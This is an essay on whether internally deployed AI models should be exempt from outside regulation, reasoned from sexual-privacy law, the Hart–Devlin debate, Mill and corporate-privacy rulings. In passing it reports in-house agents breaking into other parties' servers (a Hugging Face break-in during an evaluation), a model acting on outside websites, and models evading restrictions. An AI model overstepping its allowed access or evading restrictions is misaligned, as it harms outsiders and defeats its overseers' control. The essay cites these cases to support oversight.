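The Sexual Offences Act 2003, which came into force on 1 May 2004, abolished the offences of buggery and gross indecency, along with section 1 of the 1967 Act and its private-place condition. The Committee of Ministers' *A.D.T. v the United Kingdom* (2010), which reviewed Britain's compliance with the judgment, describes the new law as based on consent, with no special offences for private homosexual acts between adults.

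The rule on lavatories lasted longer. The government first proposed a general offence of sex in public, which would have depended on whether other people were likely to see. *Ordinary Folk and Cottaging* (Paul Johnson, 2007) describes how the House of Lords insisted instead on a specific offence of sexual activity in a public lavatory, which applies whether or not anyone sees or minds. The offence formally applies to both sexes, but by the end of 2005 prosecutors had brought cases against 63 men and no women.

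The two-person rule is a poor model for regulation. It applied only to men who had sex with men. A heterosexual couple could invite any number of women and heterosexual men to join them, and so could two women. The Irish senator David Norris called the 1967 Act "incompetently phrased, mean-minded, parsimonious and begrudging", and he was right about this rule. For AI, the Act is useful mainly as a record of ways, some of them bad, that a legislature can define "private".

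### Who is in the room and what gets out

When Parliament made privacy a legal condition in the 1967 Act, it did not assume that a place was private merely because outsiders could not enter. It kept special restrictions on sex in hospital wards, barracks and ships' cabins, all of which were closed to the public. The Act therefore does not support the usual argument for leaving in-house AI alone, which treats whatever happens inside the company as private. The restrictions are also poor arguments for regulating AI companies, because most of them were unjust and they concerned relations among people inside the institution, not harm to people outside it.

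Like the Act's head count, which depends only on who is present, the definition of internal deployment depends only on who can use the model. Adding a numerical threshold, such as an exemption for any model that fewer than fifty employees can use, would make the definition more precise and easy to apply, but a regulator would learn very little from it about what the model was doing. One engineer can set a thousand copies of an agent to work overnight, and an entire company may use a model only to summarize meetings.

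The approach in A.D.T. is more promising, but it needs adapting for AI. The judges asked how likely it was that others would "become aware" of what was going on. That was a good question about sex at home because, infection aside, outsiders who never learn of it can hardly suffer from it. Applied literally to AI, the question would reward secrecy, since a developer could make its models more "private" by telling people less about them. The equivalent question for an in-house model is how likely its actions or output are to affect people outside the company, whether or not they ever find out.

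A fully contained model would easily pass such a test, but much in-house work is harder to classify, and engineers cannot plan around a phrase like "at some point". The two-person rule was unfair, but it was clear enough for A.D.T.'s barrister to tell him exactly what his legal position was. A legislature could recover some of that certainty by choosing facts that are easy to check and relevant to outsiders, such as whether the model can reach the internet or change software that customers use.

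The court's treatment of likelihood could give developers some reassurance. The government had called publicity inevitable, but the judges wanted evidence. By the same reasoning, a regulator should not be able to ban an in-house model just because it might conceivably escape.

The A.D.T. judgment offers AI developers only limited support. If A.D.T.'s tape had leaked, the main victims would have been the five men on it, so the judges had no reason to weigh a small chance of a very large harm to strangers. They also gave the state little discretion to interfere because the case concerned an intimate part of a person's life. A company's premises may have some privacy under Article 8, but running software is not intimate in that sense.

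### Who has to prove it

Section 1(6), which required the prosecution to prove its case, was one of the better parts of the Act. A state that wants to imprison someone for what he did in his bedroom should bear that burden. A developer might ask for a similar rule that exempted in-house use until a regulator proved that it had affected somebody outside.

Such a regulator, however, could seldom prove anything. The police who arrested 38 people at Johnson's party had been inside the flat and seen the guests, and they still gave up because of difficulties of proof. The prosecution of A.D.T. succeeded because he had filmed the evidence himself and officers with a warrant had found it. Developers also keep records, often very detailed, of what their models do. But a regulator that does not know a model exists can't ask for its logs or persuade a judge to issue a warrant for them.

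Section 1(3) suggests a way around this. Parliament made the accused prove that he had not known of his partner's disability, presumably because he was best placed to know. A developer is similarly well placed to know what its model can reach and where its output goes. A law could require a developer claiming an exemption from reporting to show that it qualifies, while still requiring the state to prove any offence.

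This would take some of the developer's time and reduce its confidentiality, and the raid on Johnson's flat shows the risk of giving officials wide powers of entry. Police took 38 people to a station after one resentful guest telephoned them. Requiring a developer to file a description of an in-house model, and inspecting only if its answers give cause, would be far less intrusive. It would also give inspectors a better reason to visit than an anonymous call.

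## Devlin and Hart on private acts that affect society

The Wolfenden committee assumed that a legislator could say in advance which private conduct the criminal law should leave alone. Devlin denied this in his March 1959 lecture to the British Academy. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart answered him on the radio that July, and the two argued in print for years afterward. Their dispute bears on in-house AI because Devlin's most durable point was that private acts that look harmless individually may be harmful when there are enough of them.

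Devlin had given evidence to the committee and favoured reforming the old law on sex between men, according to Lee in *Radio, The Listener and The Times*, but he objected to the committee's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law* adds that he did not think public feeling against such sex was strong enough to put it beyond toleration.

### Devlin's argument

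Devlin started from the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder, or to most assaults. He argued that if the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, a victim could waive that protection. Because the law does not allow this, he concluded that the offence must be against society as well as the victim. In his view, someone who kills a willing victim may be no danger to anybody else, but he threatens the principle that human life is sacred.

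Devlin argued that a society is a group of people who share ideas about how to live as well as about how to govern themselves. England has adopted monogamy, for example, and a resident who thinks polygamy is better must still accept monogamy as part of the society he lives in. Devlin believed that a society would disintegrate if its people stopped agreeing about good and evil, and that it may use the law to protect whatever it needs to exist. It may punish treason because it needs a government, and Devlin thought it needed a common morality just as much.

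Devlin concluded that laws against immorality, like laws against treason, could have "no theoretical limits". He thought it as mistaken to define a sphere of private morality as to define one of private subversion.

Devlin expected people to object that some sins affect only the sinner, as when a man gets drunk every night in his own home. He asked his audience to suppose that "a quarter or a half of the population" did the same. That would be a different sort of society, he argued, and no theory could set the number of drunkards needed before Parliament may act.

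Devlin wanted legislators to use this power sparingly. He thought they should tolerate as much individual freedom as the integrity of society allows, and be slow to act in any new matter of morals, since indignation may fade within a generation and leave a law that is awkward to repeal. They should also respect privacy as far as possible, but as one factor to weigh rather than a fixed boundary. He compared the problem to a house beside a busy road, where the owner needs vans to stop outside and other people need to get past. Courts restrict both the owner and the other road users a little, rather than dividing the road into private and public parts.

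Devlin gave privacy some weight and advised delay, which an AI developer might like, but his tolerance was for matters of conscience. A company's choice of which model writes its software is hardly one. Devlin noted that much regulatory law rests on "the opposite principle", that individual choice must give way to the convenience of the many. On his scheme, rules about which model a company uses would belong to that kind of law, as speed limits do.

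Devlin said that when an injured citizen asks for the law's help, "privacy must be irrelevant". He was willing to weigh privacy only where everyone involved had consented and the injury was to morals alone.

### Hart's replies

Hart first replied in "Immorality and Treason", a 25-minute talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 14 July 1959, which *The Listener* printed two weeks later. Devlin's comparison with treason had outraged him. During the war he had known the codebreaker Alan Turing, who killed himself after a conviction under the law that the committee wanted to change. Hart's answer, as Lee summarizes it, was that private sex lacks the public aim and public consequences of treason. Hart also attacked Devlin's use of public disgust as a sign that tolerance had reached its limit. He said a legislator should first ask whether the disgust rested on "ignorance, superstition, or misunderstanding",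 and whether people understood the misery and blackmail that punishment caused.

Part of this argument was too hasty, because an act can be hidden from the public and still be aimed at it. Cane (2006), in *Taking Law Seriously*, points out that most traitors work as secretly as they can, and that treason is a crime whether or not it does any damage.

Hart made a stronger case in *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), part of which Burra (2018) reprints in the course reader *HUL 360*. He separated two claims that critics of Mill tended to confuse. The moderate thesis, as he called it, is that society may punish immorality because it weakens the shared morality that holds society together. The extreme thesis is that enforcing morality is valuable even if society would hold together without it. He thought Devlin mostly held the moderate thesis, which depends on the factual claim that private deviation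 from accepted sexual morals threatens a society's existence, as treason does.

Devlin offered no evidence of this beyond a passing remark about what history shows. Hart replied that no reputable historian believed it, and that it deserved no more respect than the Emperor Justinian's statement that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspected Devlin of treating morality as "a single seamless web", so that anyone who broke a sexual rule was likely to turn to theft or violence too. He also accused Devlin of moving from the sensible idea that every society needs some shared morality to the absurd one that a society is identical with its current morality. If that were true, any change in morals would destroy the society, but Hart thought such a change was more like a peaceful change of constitution.

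Hart also argued that when the law refuses to let people consent to their own injury, it may be protecting them from themselves, which is paternalism, rather than punishing wickedness. Mill would have objected to paternalism, but Hart thought Mill had wrongly assumed that ordinary people have the settled desires of a middle-aged man. Because Hart would let the law prevent harm even to people who consented to it, a developer could not rely on him to argue against outside inspection.

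Most later writers think Hart won, and Feinberg (1987), in *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, expects most readers to find Devlin's claim about disintegration beyond rescue. He takes some of Devlin's other arguments more seriously, including the argument that judges punish a wicked thief more than a pitiable one, which would be odd if the law were concerned only with harm. Cuypers defends a qualified moral conservatism against Hart, even on sex. Cane complains that Hart put the burden of proof on Devlin by starting from a presumption in favour of liberty, although neither man had hard evidence about how societies fare with or without moral laws. The complaint is fair, but Devlin was defending a power to imprison people, and it seems reasonable to expect evidence from anyone who claims such a power.

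Hart proposed asking whether a supposedly immoral act harms anyone apart from its effect on shared morals and, if not, whether it damages society by weakening those morals. He and Devlin disagreed only about acts that do no harm of the first kind. An in-house agent that gets into a stranger's server does cause such harm, and Hart and Devlin agree that the law may then intervene. Neither supports exempting conduct that injures outsiders just because it began on private premises.

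### Mill on trade and precautions

Mill had already considered businesses in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. "Trade is a social act", he wrote, because anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. He supported free trade because he thought most restrictions on trade failed to achieve their purpose and so did more harm than good, and he was explicit that free trade rests on different grounds from individual liberty. He treated how far the state should make employers protect workers in dangerous jobs, or stop sellers adulterating food, as a question about what works. He thought it "in principle undeniable" that the state may control businesses for such ends.

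Mill's principle can cover in-house models even if the developer does not sell them, because he put "production for purposes of trade", as well as selling, within the part of conduct that society is competent to restrain. A model that writes code for a product is part of production. Only a model whose work never contributes to anything on sale would fall outside his words, and even then he would ask whether it affected anyone else.

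Mill recognized a liberty that belongs to groups. Any number of people may settle by agreement the things that concern them jointly, provided that these concern "no persons but themselves". This is probably the passage in Mill that best supports the private-sphere argument. It would cover a company's decision to let its staff use a model that really was sealed off, but not a decision that concerns anyone outside the agreement.

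He also thought that governments may take precautions against crimes and accidents, but that this power is far more open to abuse than the power to punish afterwards, because almost anything a free person does could make some crime easier. Developers have good reason to quote that passage, since a capable model, like a telephone, can assist many crimes.

Mill's example was poison. If people used poisons only for murder, the state could ban them, but people also need them for innocent purposes, and a ban would stop both. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would make poisons expensive and sometimes impossible to get. So Mill proposed a label on the bottle and a register in the shop, where the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity, and the purpose the buyer gave. He used Jeremy Bentham's term for this, "preappointed evidence". The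 register would hardly hinder an honest buyer but would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection.

Another of Mill's examples is easy to misuse. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Mill thought a passer-by may pull him back if he is certain to fall, but should warn him and let him decide if there is only a danger. The example does not show that a mere danger never justifies compulsion, because the man risks only his own life. Mill did not suggest that he could decide to run the same risk on behalf of people standing underneath.

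Mill's treatment of drunkenness is closer to the case of a developer with a bad record. He thought the law should not interfere with ordinary drunkenness, but that it could forbid a man once convicted of violence while drunk from getting drunk again. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models had already broken into someone else's computers could fairly face restrictions that its competitors did not.

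### Many drinkers and many copies

If half the country were drunk every night, as in Devlin's example, there would be more fights and more neglected children. We can call these harms without relying on his theory of morals and social disintegration. It is less clear whether Mill's principle covers such effects. Simmonds (1998), in *Law and morality*, asks whether it should count only the immediate effects of an act or "more remote and diffuse effects as well". The principle would ignore real damage if it counted only immediate effects, but counting every remote effect would leave hardly anything private.

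Mill answered that the law should act against the damage drinking causes and leave the drinking itself alone. If a man fails to support his children because of idleness or any other avoidable cause, the law may compel him to support them. This works only while the courts can handle the number of such failures, and Devlin argued that there might be too many.

Cane also worries that the total effect of many acts may not be a fair reason to coerce any one person. If one man stopped drinking at home, national drunkenness would barely change.

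Ten thousand AI agents working all night may do harm even though one agent tidying one file is harmless. Devlin's example is poor support for this conclusion, however, because many people making the same choice are different from one company running many copies of one system.

The developer decides how many copies run and what they have access to, and it can usually stop them all, whereas a drinker doesn't decide how many other people drink. Cane's worry about fairness therefore hardly arises, because the developer is responsible for the total. For the same reason, the developer cannot defend itself by considering the effect of each copy separately.

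The loss of liberty is different too. To reduce drinking across a country, the state has to interfere in millions of homes, and everyone in them loses some liberty. A limit on copies interferes with one company's plans. The company still loses something, perhaps a lot of money, but that loss is not multiplied by the number of copies.

Copies also tend to fail together. Suppose a thousand agents each do one task a night, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one harmful act on a given night, and when harm does occur, it is nearly always a single act. If the agents instead share a flaw and all meet its trigger at the same moment, the average is still a tenth of a harmful act per night, but there is a one in 10,000 chance each night that all thousand agents do harm at once. The developer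 might run such a system for years without an incident and take this as proof that it was safe.

Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, since they work on different tasks with different instructions. A developer can also fairly reply that it can correct a shared flaw in every copy, which nobody can do for half a nation of drinkers, though it has to find the flaw first.

Devlin's example fits better when the actors are companies. Several developers might each use in-house models to speed up their research because the others are doing so, and each might truthfully say that its contribution changes little. None controls the overall pace. The comparison is still loose, because there are only a few leading developers, each with a large share. A legislator could deal with them individually, without waiting for a quarter or a half of the industry to misbehave.

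### How much evidence a rule needs

Hart did not say how much evidence would justify a law, but his reasons for thinking laws need justification suggest that the amount depends on the law. He argued that punishment does things to people that would be wrong without a special reason, and that the threat of it also frustrates those who obey. With sexual laws, that frustration can damage a person's whole emotional life. A company that has to file a form suffers very little of this, so on Hart's reasoning the requirement can rest on much weaker evidence than a prison sentence would need.

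A ban on using unreleased models, like a ban on poisons, would stop useful work along with dangerous work. Its supporters should therefore need strong evidence that serious harm is likely and that milder rules would not prevent it. The known incidents do not show that. A politician who wanted to forbid Model 2 because in-house AI might cause society to disintegrate, and gave no more specific reason, would be repeating Devlin's mistake, and Hart's remark about earthquakes would be a fair reply.

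Supporters of a reporting duty have to show only that this kind of harm happens and that outsiders cannot learn enough about it without the duty. The break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's account of what Claude did on other people's websites are already better evidence than anything Devlin had.

The hardest case is a very large harm that has never happened. If Hart's standard required evidence from history, the law could act only after the first disaster. But as Cane observes, the criminal law already punishes attempts and the creation of some risks before anyone is hurt, though he thinks these offences fit awkwardly with the harm principle. Tests and near misses can also count as evidence if the claim is specific enough to be proved wrong. An inspector could check the claim that a model can reach outside networks and has twice evaded its restrictions, but not the claim that it threatens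 civilization, at least in that form.

Mill's register also helps when regulators cannot see an activity and so can seldom prove what happened. The shopkeeper wrote down the facts of a sale while they were easy to obtain, and nobody had to prove the customer innocent or guilty. An equivalent for in-house AI might record which model the company is using, since when, for what work, and what the model can access, without making the company wait for approval.

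An in-house model's actions can reach outsiders even though the model, unlike poison, never leaves the shop, and the owner of a damaged server may have no idea whose software did it. A developer could better object that a reporting duty is still compulsion, backed by a penalty, and that officials who receive reports tend to ask for more of them. Devlin's advice to be slow in new matters has some merit here, since old laws are hard to change. An expiry date would help. If several years of honest reports recorded no effects on outsiders, developers could use them as evidence for letting the duty lapse.

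## Court rulings on whether companies have privacy

The Wolfenden committee and the judges in A.D.T. considered the private lives of individuals. AI developers are companies, and judges in Europe and the United States have given companies some protection for their offices, files and secrets. Nearly all of these rulings are about searches and demands for information. To use them against external rules in general, a developer would have to show that they also limit what a legislature may regulate on a company's own premises.

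### A lawyer's office in Freiburg

In December 1985 a Bavarian judge received a fax accusing him of abusing his office. He was about to try a man for insulting behaviour, an employer who refused to deduct church tax from his workers' pay. The fax was signed "Klaus Wegner", possibly a false name, on behalf of an anticlerical group in a small Freiburg political party. The party's post had once gone to an office that the lawyer Gottfried Niemietz shared with a colleague, so police and prosecutors searched the office for documents that would identify Wegner. They went through four cabinets of client data and six files in little more than an hour and found nothing. Niemietz later said he had put the relevant papers aside in time and then destroyed them.

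In *Niemietz v. Germany* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that the search of a lawyer's office had breached Article 8, the right to private life. The German government had argued that the article did not cover business premises. The judges replied that people form many of their relationships at work, and that a lawyer's work cannot always be separated from the rest of his life. They also noted that the French text of the article uses "domicile" where the English uses "home", and that a domicile can include an office. But they added that a state's power to interfere "might well be more far-reaching" on business premises than elsewhere.

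The judges accepted that Germany had a legitimate reason to investigate and that putting pressure on a judge was not a trivial offence, but they objected to how the search was done. The warrant covered any document that might reveal the author, no independent observer was present, and the officers looked into clients' files. A narrower search might well have been lawful.

The judges also doubted that confidentiality could determine what Article 8 covers, because almost every business handles something confidential. The same objection would apply to a developer who argued that a model is private because it is secret.

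### Road builders and a shared server

Niemietz was an individual, and the point about forming relationships at work does not fit a company very well. In a 1989 case brought by the chemical company Hoechst, the European Community's court had ruled that Article 8 protects personal freedom and does not extend to business premises. It still required officials to have a legal basis for entering business premises and not to act arbitrarily.

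The human rights court went further in a case about a French investigation into road builders who had allegedly colluded over local contracts. On 19 November 1985 inspectors simultaneously raided 56 companies and took several thousand documents. They had no warrants, because an ordinance of 1945 did not require any. Three of the companies, which eventually paid a total of 14 million francs (about €2.1 million) in fines, complained that the raids had violated their right to respect for their home.

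In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to respect for one's home can "in certain circumstances" cover a company's head office, branches and other premises. The court accepted that the scale of the French inspectors' raids was justified, since the companies might otherwise have hidden the evidence. But the inspectors alone had decided the number, length and scope of the searches, with no judge's warrant and no senior police officer present. France argued that it was entitled to interfere more with companies than with individuals. The court held that, even if this was true, the raids were disproportionate.

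The companies asked for their fines back, but the court instead awarded each of them €5,000 and part of its legal costs. The inspectors had gathered the evidence improperly, but this did not give companies a right to fix prices in private offices.

The European ruling closest to a dispute over AI logs came out of a tax audit. In March 2004 Norwegian officials visited Bernh Larsen Holding in Bergen and demanded a copy of everything on a server it shared with other companies. The companies offered access and passwords but refused to hand over a full copy, which would include employees' private emails. The two sides compromised on a backup tape, which the tax office would keep sealed until the authorities had dealt with the companies' complaint. The tape held 112,316 files, only a small part of which were relevant to the audit.

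In *Bernh Larsen Holding AS and Others v. Norway* (2013), the court ruled five to two that there was no violation. The order to copy the server interfered with the companies' "home" and "correspondence", but the judges allowed Norway more discretion because it targeted companies rather than individuals. They did not decide whether the copying also interfered with private life, because no employee had complained.

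The safeguards were decisive. The tax office had announced the audit a year in advance, company representatives could attend when officials opened the tape, and officials had to delete the copy when they finished. No judge had approved the order beforehand, but a company that refused it faced only administrative consequences. The judges also accepted that officials did not have to rely on the companies to identify the relevant files, especially as the companies had chosen to mix their files on one server.

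The two dissenting judges in *Bernh Larsen* thought that Norwegian law was too vague about when officials could copy a whole server, and that the safeguards were too weak. They noted that the court had decided few cases about protecting data and information systems. States sometimes lose such cases, as Austria did in 2007 in *Wieser and Bicos Beteiligungen v. Austria*. New Law Journal's *Legal professional privilege* describes how officers in that case seized electronic data from a lawyer and his company without following the procedures that protect professional secrecy.

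### American agencies that want information

In the United States, the main protection is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court applies it to companies, but said in *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946) that companies do not have all the constitutional protections that individuals have.

An agency that only wants a written report needs very little justification. In the 1940s the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, obtained a court decree against twenty salt producers and their trade association over how they priced salt. The producers filed compliance reports, which the Commission accepted. About four years later it ordered them to report again, this time with details of their prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt refused. The Commission had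 not accused them of breaking the decree, and they called its order a "fishing expedition".

The Supreme Court ruled for the Commission in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). Justice Robert Jackson conceded that the Commission had no evidence of a violation, and at most "a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity". He was willing to assume that it was on a fishing expedition, and thought the law allowed this. An agency, like a grand jury, may investigate "even just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Its demand must be within its legal authority, reasonably definite and limited to relevant information. A company can ask a court to check that the demand meets these conditions, but it should first ask the agency for easier terms. Neither salt company had done so. Jackson added that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals.

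A company also cannot withhold its records on the ground that they would incriminate it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. White* (1944) that the privilege against self-incrimination belongs only to natural persons. If a developer's logs showed that its model had broken into someone else's server, the developer could not use the privilege to avoid producing them.

### American inspectors at the door

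In September 1975, an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, asked to look around Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Bill Barlow, who ran it, turned him away because he had no warrant. The statute allowed OSHA to inspect without one, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Supreme Court held that this provision was unconstitutional, because the rule against warrantless searches covers commercial premises as well as homes.

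Barlow's victory was modest. Landynski (1986) notes that OSHA can get a warrant on a weaker showing than police need to search for evidence of a crime. OSHA can show that the inspection is part of a reasonable plan, which might select workplaces by how dangerous their industry is, without having a reason to suspect the particular employer.

In a few industries, inspectors do not need a warrant. In 1982, police officers entered Joseph Burger's car-dismantling yard in Brooklyn, checked serial numbers against a police computer, found that some of the vehicles and parts were stolen, and arrested him. The Supreme Court upheld the inspection in *New York v. Burger* (1987). It reasoned that an owner in a "closely regulated" industry can expect less privacy. The government must still have a substantial interest in regulating the business and a real need for inspections without warrants, and the law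 must limit inspectors' discretion much as a warrant would.

It is uncertain whether frontier AI could become a closely regulated industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned a stone quarry, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the test is how pervasive and regular the regulation is, not how old. Rules on car dismantling were fairly recent too, but the judges in *Burger* saw the trade as a new branch of the junk business, which New York had regulated for many years. AI is not obviously a branch of any older regulated business.

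The Court has also become more reluctant to add to the industries that can be inspected without a warrant. When it refused to add hotels in City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), it said it had accepted only four industries, which were liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. States can be stricter, and New York's highest court rejected this exception to the warrant requirement under the state constitution in 1992. A legislature that wanted AI developers inspected would be wise to assume that inspectors will need warrants.

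Agencies may sometimes observe a company's property from outside without a warrant. Dow Chemical kept tight security around a 2,000-acre plant and refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect it. The agency did not seek a warrant and instead hired a commercial photographer to take pictures from the air. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, because it considered the open areas of a plant more like an open field than like places where people carry on intimate activities. It accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its buildings.

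Developers run their models indoors, so the ruling gives them a little protection from physical searches. It would probably not stop an agency from photographing the cooling equipment on a data centre's roof to estimate how much computing is done inside.

### Secrets in government files

Once an agency has a company's documents, other people may ask to see them. A trade association representing AT&T's competitors requested records of a Federal Communications Commission investigation of AT&T, according to the Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have "Personal Privacy" Interests* (2011). The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold law-enforcement records if releasing them would be an unwarranted invasion of "personal privacy", and AT&T claimed that this protection covered the company itself.

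All eight justices who took part in FCC v. AT&T (2011) rejected AT&T's claim to personal privacy. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, as quoted by the FCC, that the word "personal" suggests "a type of privacy evocative of human concerns".

The case decided only what one phrase in one statute means, not whether companies have privacy under the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) also pointed to another exemption in the same Act, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, which "clearly applies to corporations". A developer could rely on that exemption to keep its training methods from competitors. But the exemption concerns what an agency releases to the public, so it would not entitle the developer to withhold those methods from the agency.

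### Needing a warrant and being exempt from the rules

Barlow could send the inspector away, but he still had to obey the safety rules. If OSHA came back with a warrant and found an unguarded machine, he could not defend himself by saying it was on private property. The Supreme Court made the same point in *Donovan v. Dewey*, writing that the owner of commercial property has an interest in being free from unreasonable inspections, but not in "being free from any inspections".

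Niemietz, the road builders and Barlow won limits on how officials could investigate, but the rules against insulting judges, fixing prices and endangering workers survived. In 1981, Jeff Dudgeon won a ruling that Northern Ireland could not ban private sex between men, however officials enforced the ban. The private-sphere argument needs a ruling like Dudgeon's for companies, and none of the other three cases comes close to one.

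A defender of the developers could rightly reply that procedure sometimes decides whether a rule has any effect, since officials who can't enter a building may never discover what happens there. This is one reason agencies prefer compulsory reports to raids. But under Morton Salt, an American agency with statutory authority can demand a report without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

### Laboratories that must notify before they start

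European law already requires some organizations to tell the authorities about work inside a building before anything leaves it. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers the "contained use" of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work in which specific measures, such as sealed cabinets or filtered air, limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. Separate legislation covers deliberate release. Under this directive, containment only determines which set of rules applies, whereas an AI developer might offer it as a reason for exemption.

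Article 6 requires an organization to notify the authorities before it first uses any premises for such work. Its later duties depend on the risk. Britain has a similar system, which the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator, explains in *What work with GMOs requires notification?* and *GMOs and the law*.

| Work with modified micro-organisms in Britain | What the laboratory must send | When it may begin |
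|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (no or negligible risk) | A notification of the premises, before their first use | When the regulator acknowledges it, within 10 working days |
| Class 2 (low risk) | A notification of the work as well | On acknowledgement if the site has done class 2 work before; otherwise up to 45 days later |
| Classes 3 and 4 (moderate and high risk) | A notification of the work as well | Only after the regulator consents |

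Inspectors may visit a class 1 laboratory even though it does not have to notify each project. Under the *Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014*, if the regulator asks for more information about a notification, the laboratory must not start the work, or must stop it, until it has written agreement to go ahead. Until then, it may only store or destroy the organisms. It must also report later changes that affect the risk.

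All of this applies even if there is no accident and no plan to sell the organism. The burden is small for the lowest class, which involves one notification for the building and a wait of about two weeks.

The scheme would need changes before it could work for AI. Biologists can usually judge a microbe's class from what they know about related organisms, while developers and regulators have no agreed scale for in-house models. A developer may also produce new versions of a model every few days, so requiring notice of each one would be far too burdensome. One notice for each major model and each new kind of access, such as permission to use the internet, seems more workable. A developer could object that modified microbes have done little known harm and that the rules are too cautious even for laboratories. That may be right, but the objection is about how strict the rules are, not about a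 laboratory's privacy.

### Inspecting Model 2

If a safety agency, acting under a statute, demanded a written description of Model 2's work and access, Anthropic could object that the demand was vague, irrelevant or beyond the agency's powers, but not that the agency had no evidence of wrongdoing. If inspectors came to its American offices, Anthropic could ask them for a warrant. In Europe it could insist that the search be limited in scope, with safeguards against abuse and some way to challenge it. In either place it could ask the agency to keep its trade secrets confidential. But it could not refuse the demand or the inspection altogether on the ground that Model 2 never leaves the company.

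The law is less clear if the agency wants the model itself. None of these cases concerned a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. The Norwegian tape held business records, whereas a copy of the weights is a working copy of the product. Deleting the agency's copy after an inspection would not help if someone had already stolen the weights. A judge weighing proportionality might therefore allow inspectors to examine the weights on the developer's machines but not to take a copy.

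Inspectors would learn little from reading a model's billions of weights. They would want to run the model and set it tasks, which is not quite like reading a document or walking around a workshop. In Morton Salt, the justices warned that agencies could not demand just anything by calling it a "report", and a set of weights is hardly a report. An American agency would probably need a statute that explicitly allowed it to inspect models this way, and the courts would then have to decide what kind of search it was.

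Logs are more like the tape in Bernh Larsen, because they may mix the model's actions with employees' conversations and customers' data, and perhaps only a small part would interest a regulator. The ruling suggests that a European developer could not insist on selecting that part itself. But the judges disagreed, and the decision relied on specific safeguards and on a taxpayer's established duty to supply accurate information. A new AI agency without comparable safeguards might lose a similar case.

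American law is also unsettled. Pollman, a law professor, observes that the courts have not defined the scope of a corporate right to privacy. A legislature could avoid some litigation by stating in advance which logs inspectors may read, where they may test a model, and who may make copies.

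## Montana's Right to Compute Act and the case for exempting in-house AI

Courts protect companies from some searches but hardly at all from regulation, so a developer seeking freedom from external rules would do better with a statute. The closest existing law is Montana's Right to Compute Act. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and no other state had passed such a law before.

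### What the Act protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) finds that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use technological tools. The Act covers "computational resources", which means almost anything that helps people compute or handle data. Its examples include hardware, algorithms and machine learning, so an in-house model qualifies.

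The Act limits when state and local governments may restrict people's ability to "privately own or make use of" computational resources for lawful purposes. A restriction that infringes the rights to property and expression must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Such an interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public" and impossible to achieve by less restrictive means. For example, a town that closed a data centre because of its noise would have to explain why a noise limit was not enough.

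The Act gives four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
- preventing nuisances from data centres

The Act's list of government interests that can justify restrictions does not include preventing damage to outsiders from a company's in-house model. But the list is not exhaustive, and a state could easily defend a rule against breaking into other people's computers as protecting the public. The Montana Legislature's earlier draft recognized only interests in "public health or safety", but the final Act dropped that limit.

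The Act also requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards. The bill originally required a way to shut such systems down, but legislators replaced this with the policy, which the operator may write after the system is running. The requirement is mild, but it applies even if the operator built the system itself and nobody else uses it. So even Montana, the state friendliest to private computing, has an external rule for some in-house AI.

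Companies' claim to the Act's protection is less certain. The main clause refers to "citizens'" rights, and the Act names companies only in defining a "deployer", the person or body that has to write the risk policy. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that supports such laws, reads the Act as protecting organizations as well as individuals. American courts already let companies claim rights to property and speech, so they may well accept this reading.

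A local company is now testing the Act in court. In October 2026, Missoula's city council widened its definition of a data centre to keep such centres from expanding in the city (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). CubCloud AI sued on 4 November, represented by lawyers from the Goldwater Institute, an Arizona group that campaigns for limited government. They argue that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). No court appears to have ruled yet on this or any other claim under the Act.

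The Act has had some effect without a ruling. When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require a two-thirds vote of county residents for any such project. County officials did not know whether they could regulate the data centre. "We don't know what we have the power to do", the commission's chair says in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026).

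### How the Act would apply to an in-house model

These disputes are about land, water and electricity, not what a model does. If Montana tried to regulate internal deployment, a court would have to decide what "privately" means in the Act. The word seems to refer to private ownership. The Act does not require the computing to be out of public view or harmless to outsiders, and it protects a chatbot with millions of customers as much as a model that only staff can use. It therefore gives a developer no special reason to keep a model in-house.

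The words "for lawful purposes" come closest to Wolfenden's concern about injury, but they refer to the user's purpose, not the effect. OpenAI's evaluation of its models had a lawful purpose, but the break-in at Hugging Face injured someone else.

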